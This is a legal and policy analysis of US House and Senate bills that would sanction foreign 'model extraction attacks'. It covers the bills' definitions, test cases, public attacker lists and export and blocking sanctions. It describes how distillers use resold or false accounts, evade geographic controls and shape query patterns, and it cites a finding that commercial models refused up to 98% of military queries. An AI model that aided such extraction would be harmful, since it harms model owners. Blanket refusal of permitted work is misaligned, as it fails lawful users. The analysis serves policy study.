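The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. Huizenga's amendment would have added a "Division E" named after his extraction bill, but Division E of the negotiated text is a State Department authorisation act, and none of the nine divisions has the extraction bill's name. Extraction provisions could still appear inside a broader division such as "Other Matters". An early report, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match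 Acts* (2026), cites Bloomberg and lists three acts in the text, all of which restrict exports of chips or the machines that make them.

If the defence bill doesn't include the extraction provisions, their sponsors will have little time to pass them another way. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses.

### What counts as an attack

Both bills define a "model extraction attack" in nearly the same words. Someone must extract a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. They must also do at least one of the following:

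- get round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

The Senate bill covers a broader range of conduct than its sponsors describe. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) describes attackers who typically evade controls, use false credentials and break the provider's terms, but the bill requires only one of the three. The bill's title also refers to "large-scale" efforts, but its definition sets no minimum number of queries or level of harm. By contrast, the 2022 sanctions law on trade secrets requires a significant theft that poses a significant threat.

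Under both bills, a model is closed if its owner keeps the weights private, sets terms for its use, and doesn't let outsiders host or modify it without permission. Claude still qualifies when Amazon hosts it, because Anthropic permits this. The owner must be a US person, so neither bill would protect the closed models of a European developer such as Mistral.

The bills don't define "capabilities", so it's unclear whether they cover some ordinary uses of a model. For example, MiniMax's engineers could use Claude Code to write software for training a new model, without training that model on Claude's answers. The bills probably don't cover this, since the engineers would be using Claude's programming ability rather than extracting it, but an official could disagree by reading "extracting" broadly.

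Neither bill treats distillation as an attack if it follows the owner's terms, falls under an exception in those terms or has the owner's express authorisation. An owner can therefore change whether the same conduct counts as an attack by changing its terms. The House bill also recognises the terms of an authorised provider, such as a cloud company, while the Senate bill mentions only the owner's.

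### How officials may infer a purpose

The government will rarely be able to watch a foreign laboratory train a model. Both bills therefore allow officials to infer the purpose of the activity from all the circumstances, including:

- its volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing
- whether it concentrates on specific capabilities
- whether it uses several accounts in a coordinated way
- whether it coincides with the development of another AI model.

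Anthropic's description of the MiniMax campaign matches all four, because many accounts sent requests concentrated on coding and tool use while MiniMax was preparing a new model. Under the bills, officials could infer from this pattern that MiniMax meant to train on the answers, without finding any trace of Claude in the finished model.

Some honest customers would also match the list. A foreign company that tests rival coding models before releasing its own might send thousands of similar programming tasks through several staff accounts. The tests would overlap with its development schedule, but that is weak evidence because AI developers are nearly always working on another model. Under the bills, officials "may" draw the inference, so they can accept an innocent explanation. They would still have to show that the company evaded a control, used false credentials or broke a ban on training.

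### Who can be an attacker

Only foreign people and organisations can be attackers under these bills. The House bill calls them "entities of concern" and the Senate bill "persons of concern", and a foreign party can qualify in any of three ways:

- It is in a country of concern, or it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.
- It operates under the direction or control of an entity with one of those links.
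- It carries out or attempts an extraction attack on a closed model that a US person owns.

The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. The government could add others from an existing list of countries under US arms embargoes. But a foreign person anywhere in the world who carries out an attack becomes an entity of concern.

Location matters more for the operators of proxy account networks. Both bills define a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign party that knowingly gives entities of concern access to models that the owner's location rules bar them from using. But the government would have to identify only providers that are themselves entities of concern. A reseller in Vietnam with no Chinese parent or controller might not qualify unless officials could show that it took part in an attack. This looks like a drafting gap, since American officials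 will need to disrupt resellers both inside and outside China.

The definition of a reseller exempts services that help people in countries of concern reach the internet for free expression. Someone who runs a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, would not count as a fraudulent account network provider for that reason alone.

The Senate bill also defines "United States person", which the House bill does not. The term covers any company organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. A US person cannot be an attacker under the Senate bill. This would exclude a Chinese laboratory's Californian subsidiary, although the parent could be an attacker if it had directed the campaign. It would also exclude an American start-up that distilled Claude through false accounts.

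### Five test cases

| Case | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory trains on Claude's answers, obtained through resold accounts | Yes | Yes |
| A student in Switzerland trains a small model on Claude's answers, using an honest account but breaking the terms | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher in London recovers a model's last layer and trains nothing | No | No |
| A Chinese laboratory buys other users' saved conversations with Claude and trains on them | Probably not | Possibly |
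| A Chinese laboratory distils an open American model | No | No |

Congress wrote the bills for situations like the first case. The laboratory has evaded Anthropic's geographic restrictions, used misrepresented credentials and broken the ban on training. The difficulty is proving that the people using the accounts were working for the laboratory.

A Swiss student who paid for an account under their own name and evaded nothing would still count as an attacker for breaking the ban on training. Switzerland isn't a country of concern, so the student would become an entity of concern only through the attack. Officials are unlikely to pursue such a case, but both bills require the government to determine which entities of concern have carried out attacks, and neither lets it disregard small ones. The definition could also cover the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who openly described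 training a model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, unless an exception in the company's terms applied.

A researcher who recovers a model's last layer is outside the definition because they are not building or improving another model, but they might have trouble convincing officials of this. Carlini and colleagues needed tens of millions of queries to measure GPT-3.5's width, and the volume and structure of queries are among the circumstances that can suggest an intention to train a model. Carlini's group had OpenAI's permission, which would have protected them anyway. A foreign researcher without permission would have to rely on their stated purpose, and could lose that protection if they later used what they had learned to improve their own model.

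The House bill probably doesn't cover a laboratory that buys saved conversations with Claude. The bill refers to "extracting" capabilities, but then requires that "such querying" meet one of the three conditions. The laboratory has not queried Claude. The original users did, but they wanted answers to their questions and had no plan to train a model, so nobody both made the queries and had the forbidden purpose.

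In the Senate bill, the conditions apply to "such extraction" instead. Officials could argue that the laboratory extracts Claude's capabilities when it trains on the transcripts, and that this extraction takes place through fraudulent credentials if the reseller used false accounts. The argument is weaker if users with honest accounts sold their own conversations, because the laboratory never agreed to Anthropic's terms. Either bill could apply if the laboratory told the reseller which questions to ask.

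The security agencies included gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so the bills' limit to closed models excludes it. The limit also excludes companies that learn from an attacker's published work. Just Security, citing an analysis of the Chinese AI industry, points out that other Chinese laboratories can adopt extracted capabilities through open models and published techniques, without querying a closed American model themselves.

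### From assessment to public list

Each bill gives the government 180 days to determine which entities of concern have carried out extraction attacks and which are fraudulent account network providers. The department in charge would work with the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency group that handles disagreements over export licences.

The assessment must also cover the attackers' methods, any material help from foreign government bodies and, where possible, the number of attempted attacks in the previous two calendar years. It must include a strategy for working with allies and examine the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting extraction. This last part could be among the most useful, since providers have published little about how often their detectors are wrong.

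Much of the evidence would come from AI companies. The Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel where they could voluntarily report attacks. A company could therefore report a Chinese competitor but not a valuable customer. Neither bill requires the department to check a company's account against other evidence. The House text provides for companies to report to the government, and the Congressional Budget Office says the committee's version would also require the department to share information on threats with the companies.

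A report to Congress would be due 210 days after the bill became law. It would go to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees and be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The House bill requires annual updates for three years, while the Senate bill's wording appears to require four. Only a separate guide to best practices would have to be public.

The government would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and organisations that had carried out or directed attacks in the past year. If a bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials finished the assessment on the last permitted day, 30 June, the list would cover attacks since mid-2026. The security agencies date StepFun's campaign to late 2025 and early 2026, so StepFun would appear in the assessment but not on the list, unless officials found more recent attacks. The list would also exclude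 resellers that only provided accounts, but the report to Congress would name them.

The drafts differ mainly over which department is in charge:

| | House bill, April | House amendment, June | Senate bill, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the assessment | State | Commerce | Commerce |
| Adds countries of concern | State | Commerce | Commerce |
| Reports to Congress | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |
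| Publishes the attackers list | State, for up to five years | Commerce, for up to five years | Commerce, with no end date |

The April version divided the work awkwardly, because State would have carried out the assessment while Commerce consulted companies, received their reports and told Congress the results. Putting Commerce in charge of everything avoids this division. Commerce also maintains the Entity List, so it has experience tracing companies and their affiliates. The disadvantage is that it is supposed to promote American business, and the companies making the accusations are among the country's most important software exporters. State would have had less reason to favour them, but perhaps more reason to delay a listing that might upset negotiations with Beijing.

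### The objection to private terms

The most detailed public criticism of the House bill is Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Maldonado wants Congress to pass the bill, but with changes. The first is that federal sanctions should not depend on providers' terms of service, because these are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and forbid much that poses little or no security risk. Maldonado would instead have the bill cover only intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities.

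One reply is that the law often depends on a private owner's permission. Trespass, for example, depends on whether the landowner has let someone in. The bills also punish a breach of terms only if it is connected with building another model. And the narrower definition would miss some serious cases. A foreign company could, without committing account fraud, open accounts in its own name in a country where Anthropic does business and openly collect 100 million answers to train a competing model.

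Deleting the condition about training bans would not solve the problem that Maldonado describes. The first condition in both bills also covers getting around "contractual" access controls, so private terms would still matter. Adding a minimum scale might work better. If breaking a training ban counted only when someone collected more than, say, a million answers, the bills would still cover the company with 100 million answers but not the Swiss student. Distillers could try to stay below the limit by dividing the work among several companies, but officials could add up the activity of companies under common control.

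### Evidence for a public listing

Maldonado also objects that the attackers list would probably rely on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification. A mistake could seriously damage an innocent organisation. Neither bill sets a standard of proof for the assessment, and the provisions that create the list give those listed no way to see the evidence, reply to it or ask for removal. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each name, leaving out classified sources and methods.

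Just Security argues that the process for identifying attackers would make the government more accountable. Officials already base sanctions and Entity List decisions on undisclosed records. A report to Congress, a public list and regular updates would make part of that work visible. They could also show how much a particular laboratory relied on distillation, which the public record doesn't yet show.

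This is a good argument for an assessment, but Maldonado's summary is still needed. The list has to display "information about" each attacker, which could mean little more than a name and address. Both bills also bar the government from publishing a company's confidential information without its permission, so Anthropic or OpenAI could accuse an attacker and keep the most important evidence private. The agencies' September advisory named the models involved, so outsiders could spot the mistaken dates, which a bare list of companies would have hidden.

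Courts offer some protection. In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from treating Xiaomi as a Chinese military company because the evidence was too weak, and the Pentagon then took Xiaomi off its list. But a small foreign company or an individual researcher may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

Common technical standards would also help officials check what companies tell them. Maldonado wants NIST to develop standards for detecting extraction and tracing it to those responsible. Neither extraction bill requires a listing to meet such a standard.

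### Research and open-source development

Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The bills already protect some of this work because they cover only closed models, and a researcher who doesn't train a model isn't an attacker under their definitions. Someone who wants to train one can ask the provider for permission.

Those protections are weakest for research on distillation itself. If a foreign team repeated Javaheri and colleagues' tests of distillation defences without the provider's permission, it would be extracting capabilities to train another model. It could argue only that its models were small and its purpose was scientific, and neither is an excuse under the bills. Permission is a poor substitute for a legal exemption because the provider could refuse a study that might show its defences don't work.

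Open-source developers face a related risk. A European group might train an open model on a public dataset without knowing that someone had collected part of it from Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms. Under the House bill, the group could argue that it hadn't queried Claude. That argument is less certain to succeed under the Senate bill, which uses the broader word "extraction" and whose definition of an attack doesn't require the group to have known where the data came from.

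A blanket exemption for universities would be easy to abuse. Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University have already published joint work on distillation, and a laboratory could present a much larger effort to collect a model's answers as an academic project. A narrower exemption could cover small studies that publish their methods and don't put the resulting model into a commercial product. This would protect most honest research and be of little use to a company that needs millions of answers.

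Maldonado's last objection concerns the US government's own conduct. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. That gives officials a reason to train around the refusals. Maldonado accepts that distilling a lawfully licensed model differs from using fraudulent accounts, but wants Congress to make the distinction explicit. The bills largely do so already, since they apply only to foreign persons and exclude training the model's owner has authorised.

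## How the bills would sanction attackers, and whether that would deter them

Both bills would punish extraction by cutting attackers off from American suppliers, customers and banks. The House bill leaves the decisions to officials and the President, while the Senate bill makes the penalties mandatory unless the President waives them. Neither bill would fine attackers or compensate the companies whose models the attackers copied.

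### How the two penalties work

The milder penalty is adding the company to the Entity List. American and foreign suppliers then need a Commerce Department licence to send it most American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that depend on them, including advanced chips. A listing doesn't freeze the company's money, and Americans can still buy from it, invest in it and use its models. But IAPS argued in March 2026 that listing a company also signals to cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment makers that dealing with it is risky, so some may drop it even where the law doesn't require it.

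Blocking sanctions stop nearly all dealings between Americans and the sanctioned party. An American bank holding a blocked laboratory's money has to freeze it, although the laboratory still owns it. American companies can't sell to the laboratory, buy from it or invest in it without the government's permission. Under a long-standing Treasury rule, the same applies to any company in which blocked parties together own at least half. Foreign banks often refuse a blocked company's business too, because they don't want to lose access to dollars.

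Anyone who breaks a blocking order under either bill would face the penalties in IEEPA, the main US sanctions statute. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to a Treasury regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, set the civil figure in January 2025. Agencies normally raise such figures every year, but OMB told them to skip 2026 in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, because a lapse in government funding left no inflation figure for October 2025.

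An American company that paid a blocked laboratory $1,000 could owe $377,700, and one that sold it $5 million of cloud computing could owe $10 million. These penalties mainly threaten the attacker's business partners, since the attacker is usually out of reach. The civil penalty doesn't require wilfulness, so Anthropic could in principle owe one for serving a blocked laboratory that had deceived it with false accounts, though the Treasury would probably allow for the deception.

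### What each bill requires

The table compares the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April with the one introduced in the U.S. Senate in August.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of officials decides by majority vote | Commerce must add every attacker it identifies |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
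| Related companies | The committee also votes on "affiliates", judged by ownership of 50% or more | Commerce must also list subsidiaries owned 50% or more |
| Account resellers | The committee votes on those that facilitated attacks; the President may block them | Commerce must list those that facilitated attacks; the President must block them |
| Exceptions to blocking | Food, medicine and humanitarian aid; US intelligence, police and security work; admitting foreigners under UN agreements | The same, except for the UN agreements |
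| Waiver | None, since the President can simply decline to act | The President may waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest and explaining why |

A majority vote under the House bill might not produce a listing. The administration has already held back a DeepSeek listing that an interagency panel had approved, as Stan reported in June. Under the Senate bill, the President could still choose not to sanction DeepSeek, but would have to give Congress a written reason.

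The ownership rules are meant to stop an attacker from buying chips through a company it controls. If a laboratory owns 30% of a data-centre business directly and another 25% through a holding company, its total is 55%, and the business counts as a subsidiary. The Senate bill doesn't extend a listing to parent companies, so listing DeepSeek would not automatically list its parent, High-Flyer. The word "affiliate" in the House bill might cover a parent.

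Commerce has its own, broader ownership rule, which would extend every Entity List restriction to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. Unless Commerce revives it, the bills' ownership clauses will determine which related companies face export restrictions.

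Oddly, the Senate bill would apply its harsher penalty to individuals but not its milder one. Only an "entity" can go on the Entity List, and the bill's definition of a person treats individuals and entities as separate categories, so a Swiss student who trains a small model on Claude's answers could not be listed. The blocking clause, however, covers every "person of concern" that officials identify. If they identified the student, the President would have to freeze the student's American assets or send Congress a report explaining the waiver. The House bill would let the President take no action in such a case.

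A listing would hardly affect resellers, because they need accounts and payment cards more than American chips. Blocking sanctions could affect them more by making banks, payment companies and cloud platforms refuse their business. But a reseller that already uses invented names and stolen cards can reopen under another name.

### The attacks that the House vote would miss

Both bills give officials 180 days to identify attackers and another 30 days to report to Congress and act on the Entity List. If either became law on 1 January 2027, and officials used all the time allowed, the dates would be:

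| Date | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 (day 180) | First assessment complete | First assessment complete |
| 30 July 2027 (day 210) | Committee votes on attackers identified in later, routine assessments | Commerce adds attackers from the first and later assessments |
| No deadline | President may block attackers from either kind of assessment | President must block attackers from either kind of assessment |

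The House clause would require the committee to vote on those who conducted or facilitated attacks "after the date of the completion" of the first assessment. It also refers to the bill's section on routine assessments, which cover attacks that happen after the first assessment is finished. On the dates above, the committee would only have to consider attacks between 30 June and 30 July 2027. The bill would not require a vote on the companies behind the campaigns that Anthropic and the security agencies have described so far, unless those companies attacked again in those 30 days.

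This is probably a mistake. IAPS and Just Security both describe the vote as covering the attackers identified in the assessment, which would make more sense. Officials might also stretch the clause to cover an old attack discovered after day 180. But as written, the House bill lets the President freeze a laboratory's property over a 2026 campaign without requiring anyone to consider the milder penalty. The clause also sets only one deadline, so the committee might not have to vote on attackers identified in 2028.

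The gap matters less because Commerce can already list companies for acting against US security interests. Congress could close the gap by deleting the words that limit the vote to later attacks.

### A laboratory that rents its chips abroad

Suppose officials identify a Beijing laboratory as an attacker. The laboratory publishes its models' weights, sells access to the models through an API, and trains on American chips that it rents in Malaysia.

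The Entity List would add little to the controls on the most advanced chips, because Commerce already requires a licence to send these to any company headquartered in China. A listed laboratory could lose access to other American hardware and software, and to chips that Commerce lets unlisted Chinese companies buy. For example, Sun (2026) notes in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that the Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue. A listed laboratory would have a poor chance of getting a licence for that chip.

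A listing alone would not normally have stopped the Malaysian data centre from renting chips to the laboratory, because Commerce did not treat providing cloud computing as an export. It said so in 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The Commerce rule of November 2026 changed this for Chinese companies, whether or not they are on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. On the timetable above, the laboratory would probably lose its largest rentals months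 before either bill's penalties took effect.

Smaller rentals could continue under the rule, which sets its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed, counted across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The 2,000 H800 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would total about 32 million, far above the threshold. The 512 it used for the reinforcement learning of an early version of R1 would total about 8 million, which is below the threshold if no other Chinese customer were renting from the same data centre. The rule can therefore make it much harder to pretrain a large model, but a developer could still distil a closed model's answers into an existing one.

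Blocking sanctions would hurt this laboratory more. It couldn't sell API access to Americans, raise money from American investors or rent from an American cloud company anywhere in the world. Fedasiuk thinks Chinese developers could also lose business customers in the West, the customers they are courting most actively. A Malaysian data centre that relied on American banks might also stop renting to the laboratory, even if the rental was below the threshold.

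If the laboratory were placed on the Entity List, an American start-up that had downloaded its open model could keep using the model, because the list restricts what Americans send to the laboratory. Under blocking sanctions, the start-up would have to stop paying for the laboratory's API and technical support. Just Security says there would be hard questions about companies that have built products on the open weights, even if the weights came with a permissive licence.

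Two features of US law would help those companies. IEEPA doesn't let the President restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the government from banning TikTok. In 2024, an appeals court ruled that nobody could own Tornado Cash's unchangeable open-source programs, which hide the origin of cryptocurrency payments, so the Treasury could not block them. A court might treat published weights similarly, but a laboratory that still claims rights in its model has a closer connection to it than Tornado Cash's developers had to those programs. Until the Treasury or a court settled the question, cautious companies might switch models.

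Either penalty would require American cloud companies to screen customers for links to the laboratory. Blocking sanctions would also require them to end the laboratory's contracts and freeze any prepaid balance. Many cloud companies also host Chinese open models for other customers, and would need to know whether they could continue. Just Security recommends that the government give companies time to wind down contracts and that it issue general licences, which permit a class of transactions without individual applications, but neither bill requires these measures.

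### Whether the threat would change anyone's behaviour

FDD Action argues that the House bill's sanctions would make attacks "cost more than they yield". Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, told PBS that stopping extraction was critical because American models had gained "transformative cyber capabilities". The sanctions would deter a laboratory only if it has something to lose and believes the government will take it away.

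Suppose a laboratory expects a campaign to save it $50 million and thinks there is a 25% chance that officials will identify and sanction it. The sanctions would have to cost the laboratory more than $200 million for the campaign to lose money on average. Alibaba could easily lose that much because it has a large international business. A start-up that sells mostly in China and already can't legally buy the best American chips might not. Once a company has been sanctioned, it has little more to lose from another attack. Commerce put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for other reasons, and the security agencies accuse it of distilling American models by mid-2026.

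A laboratory also needs a reason to stop after being caught. Under Commerce's existing rules, officials can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Neither bill offers an easier way off the list for a company that closes its false accounts.

Just Security therefore prefers optional sanctions. If the President can delay sanctions, or make them depend on what a laboratory does next, American negotiators can offer to withhold them in return for verifiable commitments. Mandatory sanctions remove that flexibility, although the Senate bill's waiver would restore some of it, because the President could tell a laboratory that a waiver depended on its behaviour.

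The argument for mandatory sanctions is that laboratories may not believe an optional threat. By early December 2026, the government had been promising consequences for distillation for more than seven months but had sanctioned no one for it. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the April plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the government's response to distillation since then has given them little reason to worry. The Senate bill's threat is the more credible of the two, but the bill requires the same severe penalties for a minor offender as for a company that ran thousands of false accounts.

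The bills go straight from export licences to blocking all property, and Congress could add a step in between. In March, Just Security recommended starting with the Entity List and building up to a new sanctions order under IEEPA. It also suggested putting laboratories on an existing Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies, whose shares Americans may not buy. That would pressure a company's investors without cutting off everyone who uses its software.

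IAPS also wants the House bill to let departments share reports of attacks confidentially within the government, and to require updates to Congress at least once a year for five years, instead of annually for three. IAPS would bar federal agencies from using models made by an "entity of concern", except for national security and research. Some developers would lose government customers, but the bill defines that term to cover every company headquartered in China. The ban would therefore punish laboratories that had never distilled an American model, and give them no reason to avoid doing so. A ban limited to identified attackers would be a better deterrent.

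Fedasiuk supports sanctions for fraud but expects determined laboratories to get around them. Laboratories could use companies in other countries that resell API access or label training data, much as Chinese buyers have used shell companies in South-East Asia to get chips. Fedasiuk would add these intermediaries to the Entity List too, forcing laboratories to use slower, more expensive channels. This seems a more realistic aim than stopping extraction. Fedasiuk regards sanctions as a backstop and gives American developers the main responsibility for securing their own APIs.

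### Dependence, retaliation and the cost to Americans

Sun argues that restrictions could make Chinese laboratories more eager to distil American models. When they can't buy foreign chips, they rely more on Chinese ones, which local governments subsidise. One development zone in Beijing reimburses 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic AI chips and 30% if it doesn't. Companies then need strong models to qualify for further support, and copying an American model is one way to get one. Washington responds with more restrictions, which restart the cycle.

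The subsidies are real, but Sun offers little evidence that they cause distillation, and acknowledges that laboratories may do it because American models are easy to access. The cycle also depends on Chinese chips being good enough to train competitive models. Sun thought in May that they still were, but The Business Times has since reported that Moonshot expects much longer gaps between model releases if it loses its foreign computing power, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet an adequate replacement. Sun argues more convincingly that even if sanctions closed off distillation, Chinese companies would have the same incentive to improve their models by other means.

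Retaliation is a more immediate risk. In September 2025, Commerce's ownership rule extended the Entity List to more than 20,000 additional companies. The Wire China (2025) described the rule, which is now suspended, as central to the sudden worsening of US-Chinese relations the following month. The two governments then agreed to suspend several measures against each other's companies.

China could reinstate trade measures that it has suspended. One set would bar 11 American companies from trading with China and making new investments there (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). Another would stop Chinese exporters from sending 16 American companies goods with both civilian and military uses (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). On 9 November 2026, China extended both suspensions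 by two months, alongside the American extension. China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, according to an article in Lawfare, so it could hurt American manufacturers outside the AI industry.

Sanctions on a small laboratory might not provoke such a response, but Alibaba would be a much harder case. The Senate bill would require Commerce to list all of Alibaba's majority-owned subsidiaries and the President to block the company's property. Alibaba's shares began trading in New York in 2014, so American investors could be unable to sell them. A President who wanted to avoid this would probably use the waiver. Alibaba, the largest distiller in Anthropic's accounts, might then escape the penalties that smaller laboratories faced.

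Sanctions would also hurt American users of open models. In July, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price, Fedasiuk reports. Blocking a laboratory would not remove its published weights from anyone's computers or erase whatever the laboratory had learned from Claude. But American companies might lose the laboratory's technical help and later improvements, while competitors in other countries kept both. Fedasiuk would have the government support American open models so that companies had a cheap alternative.
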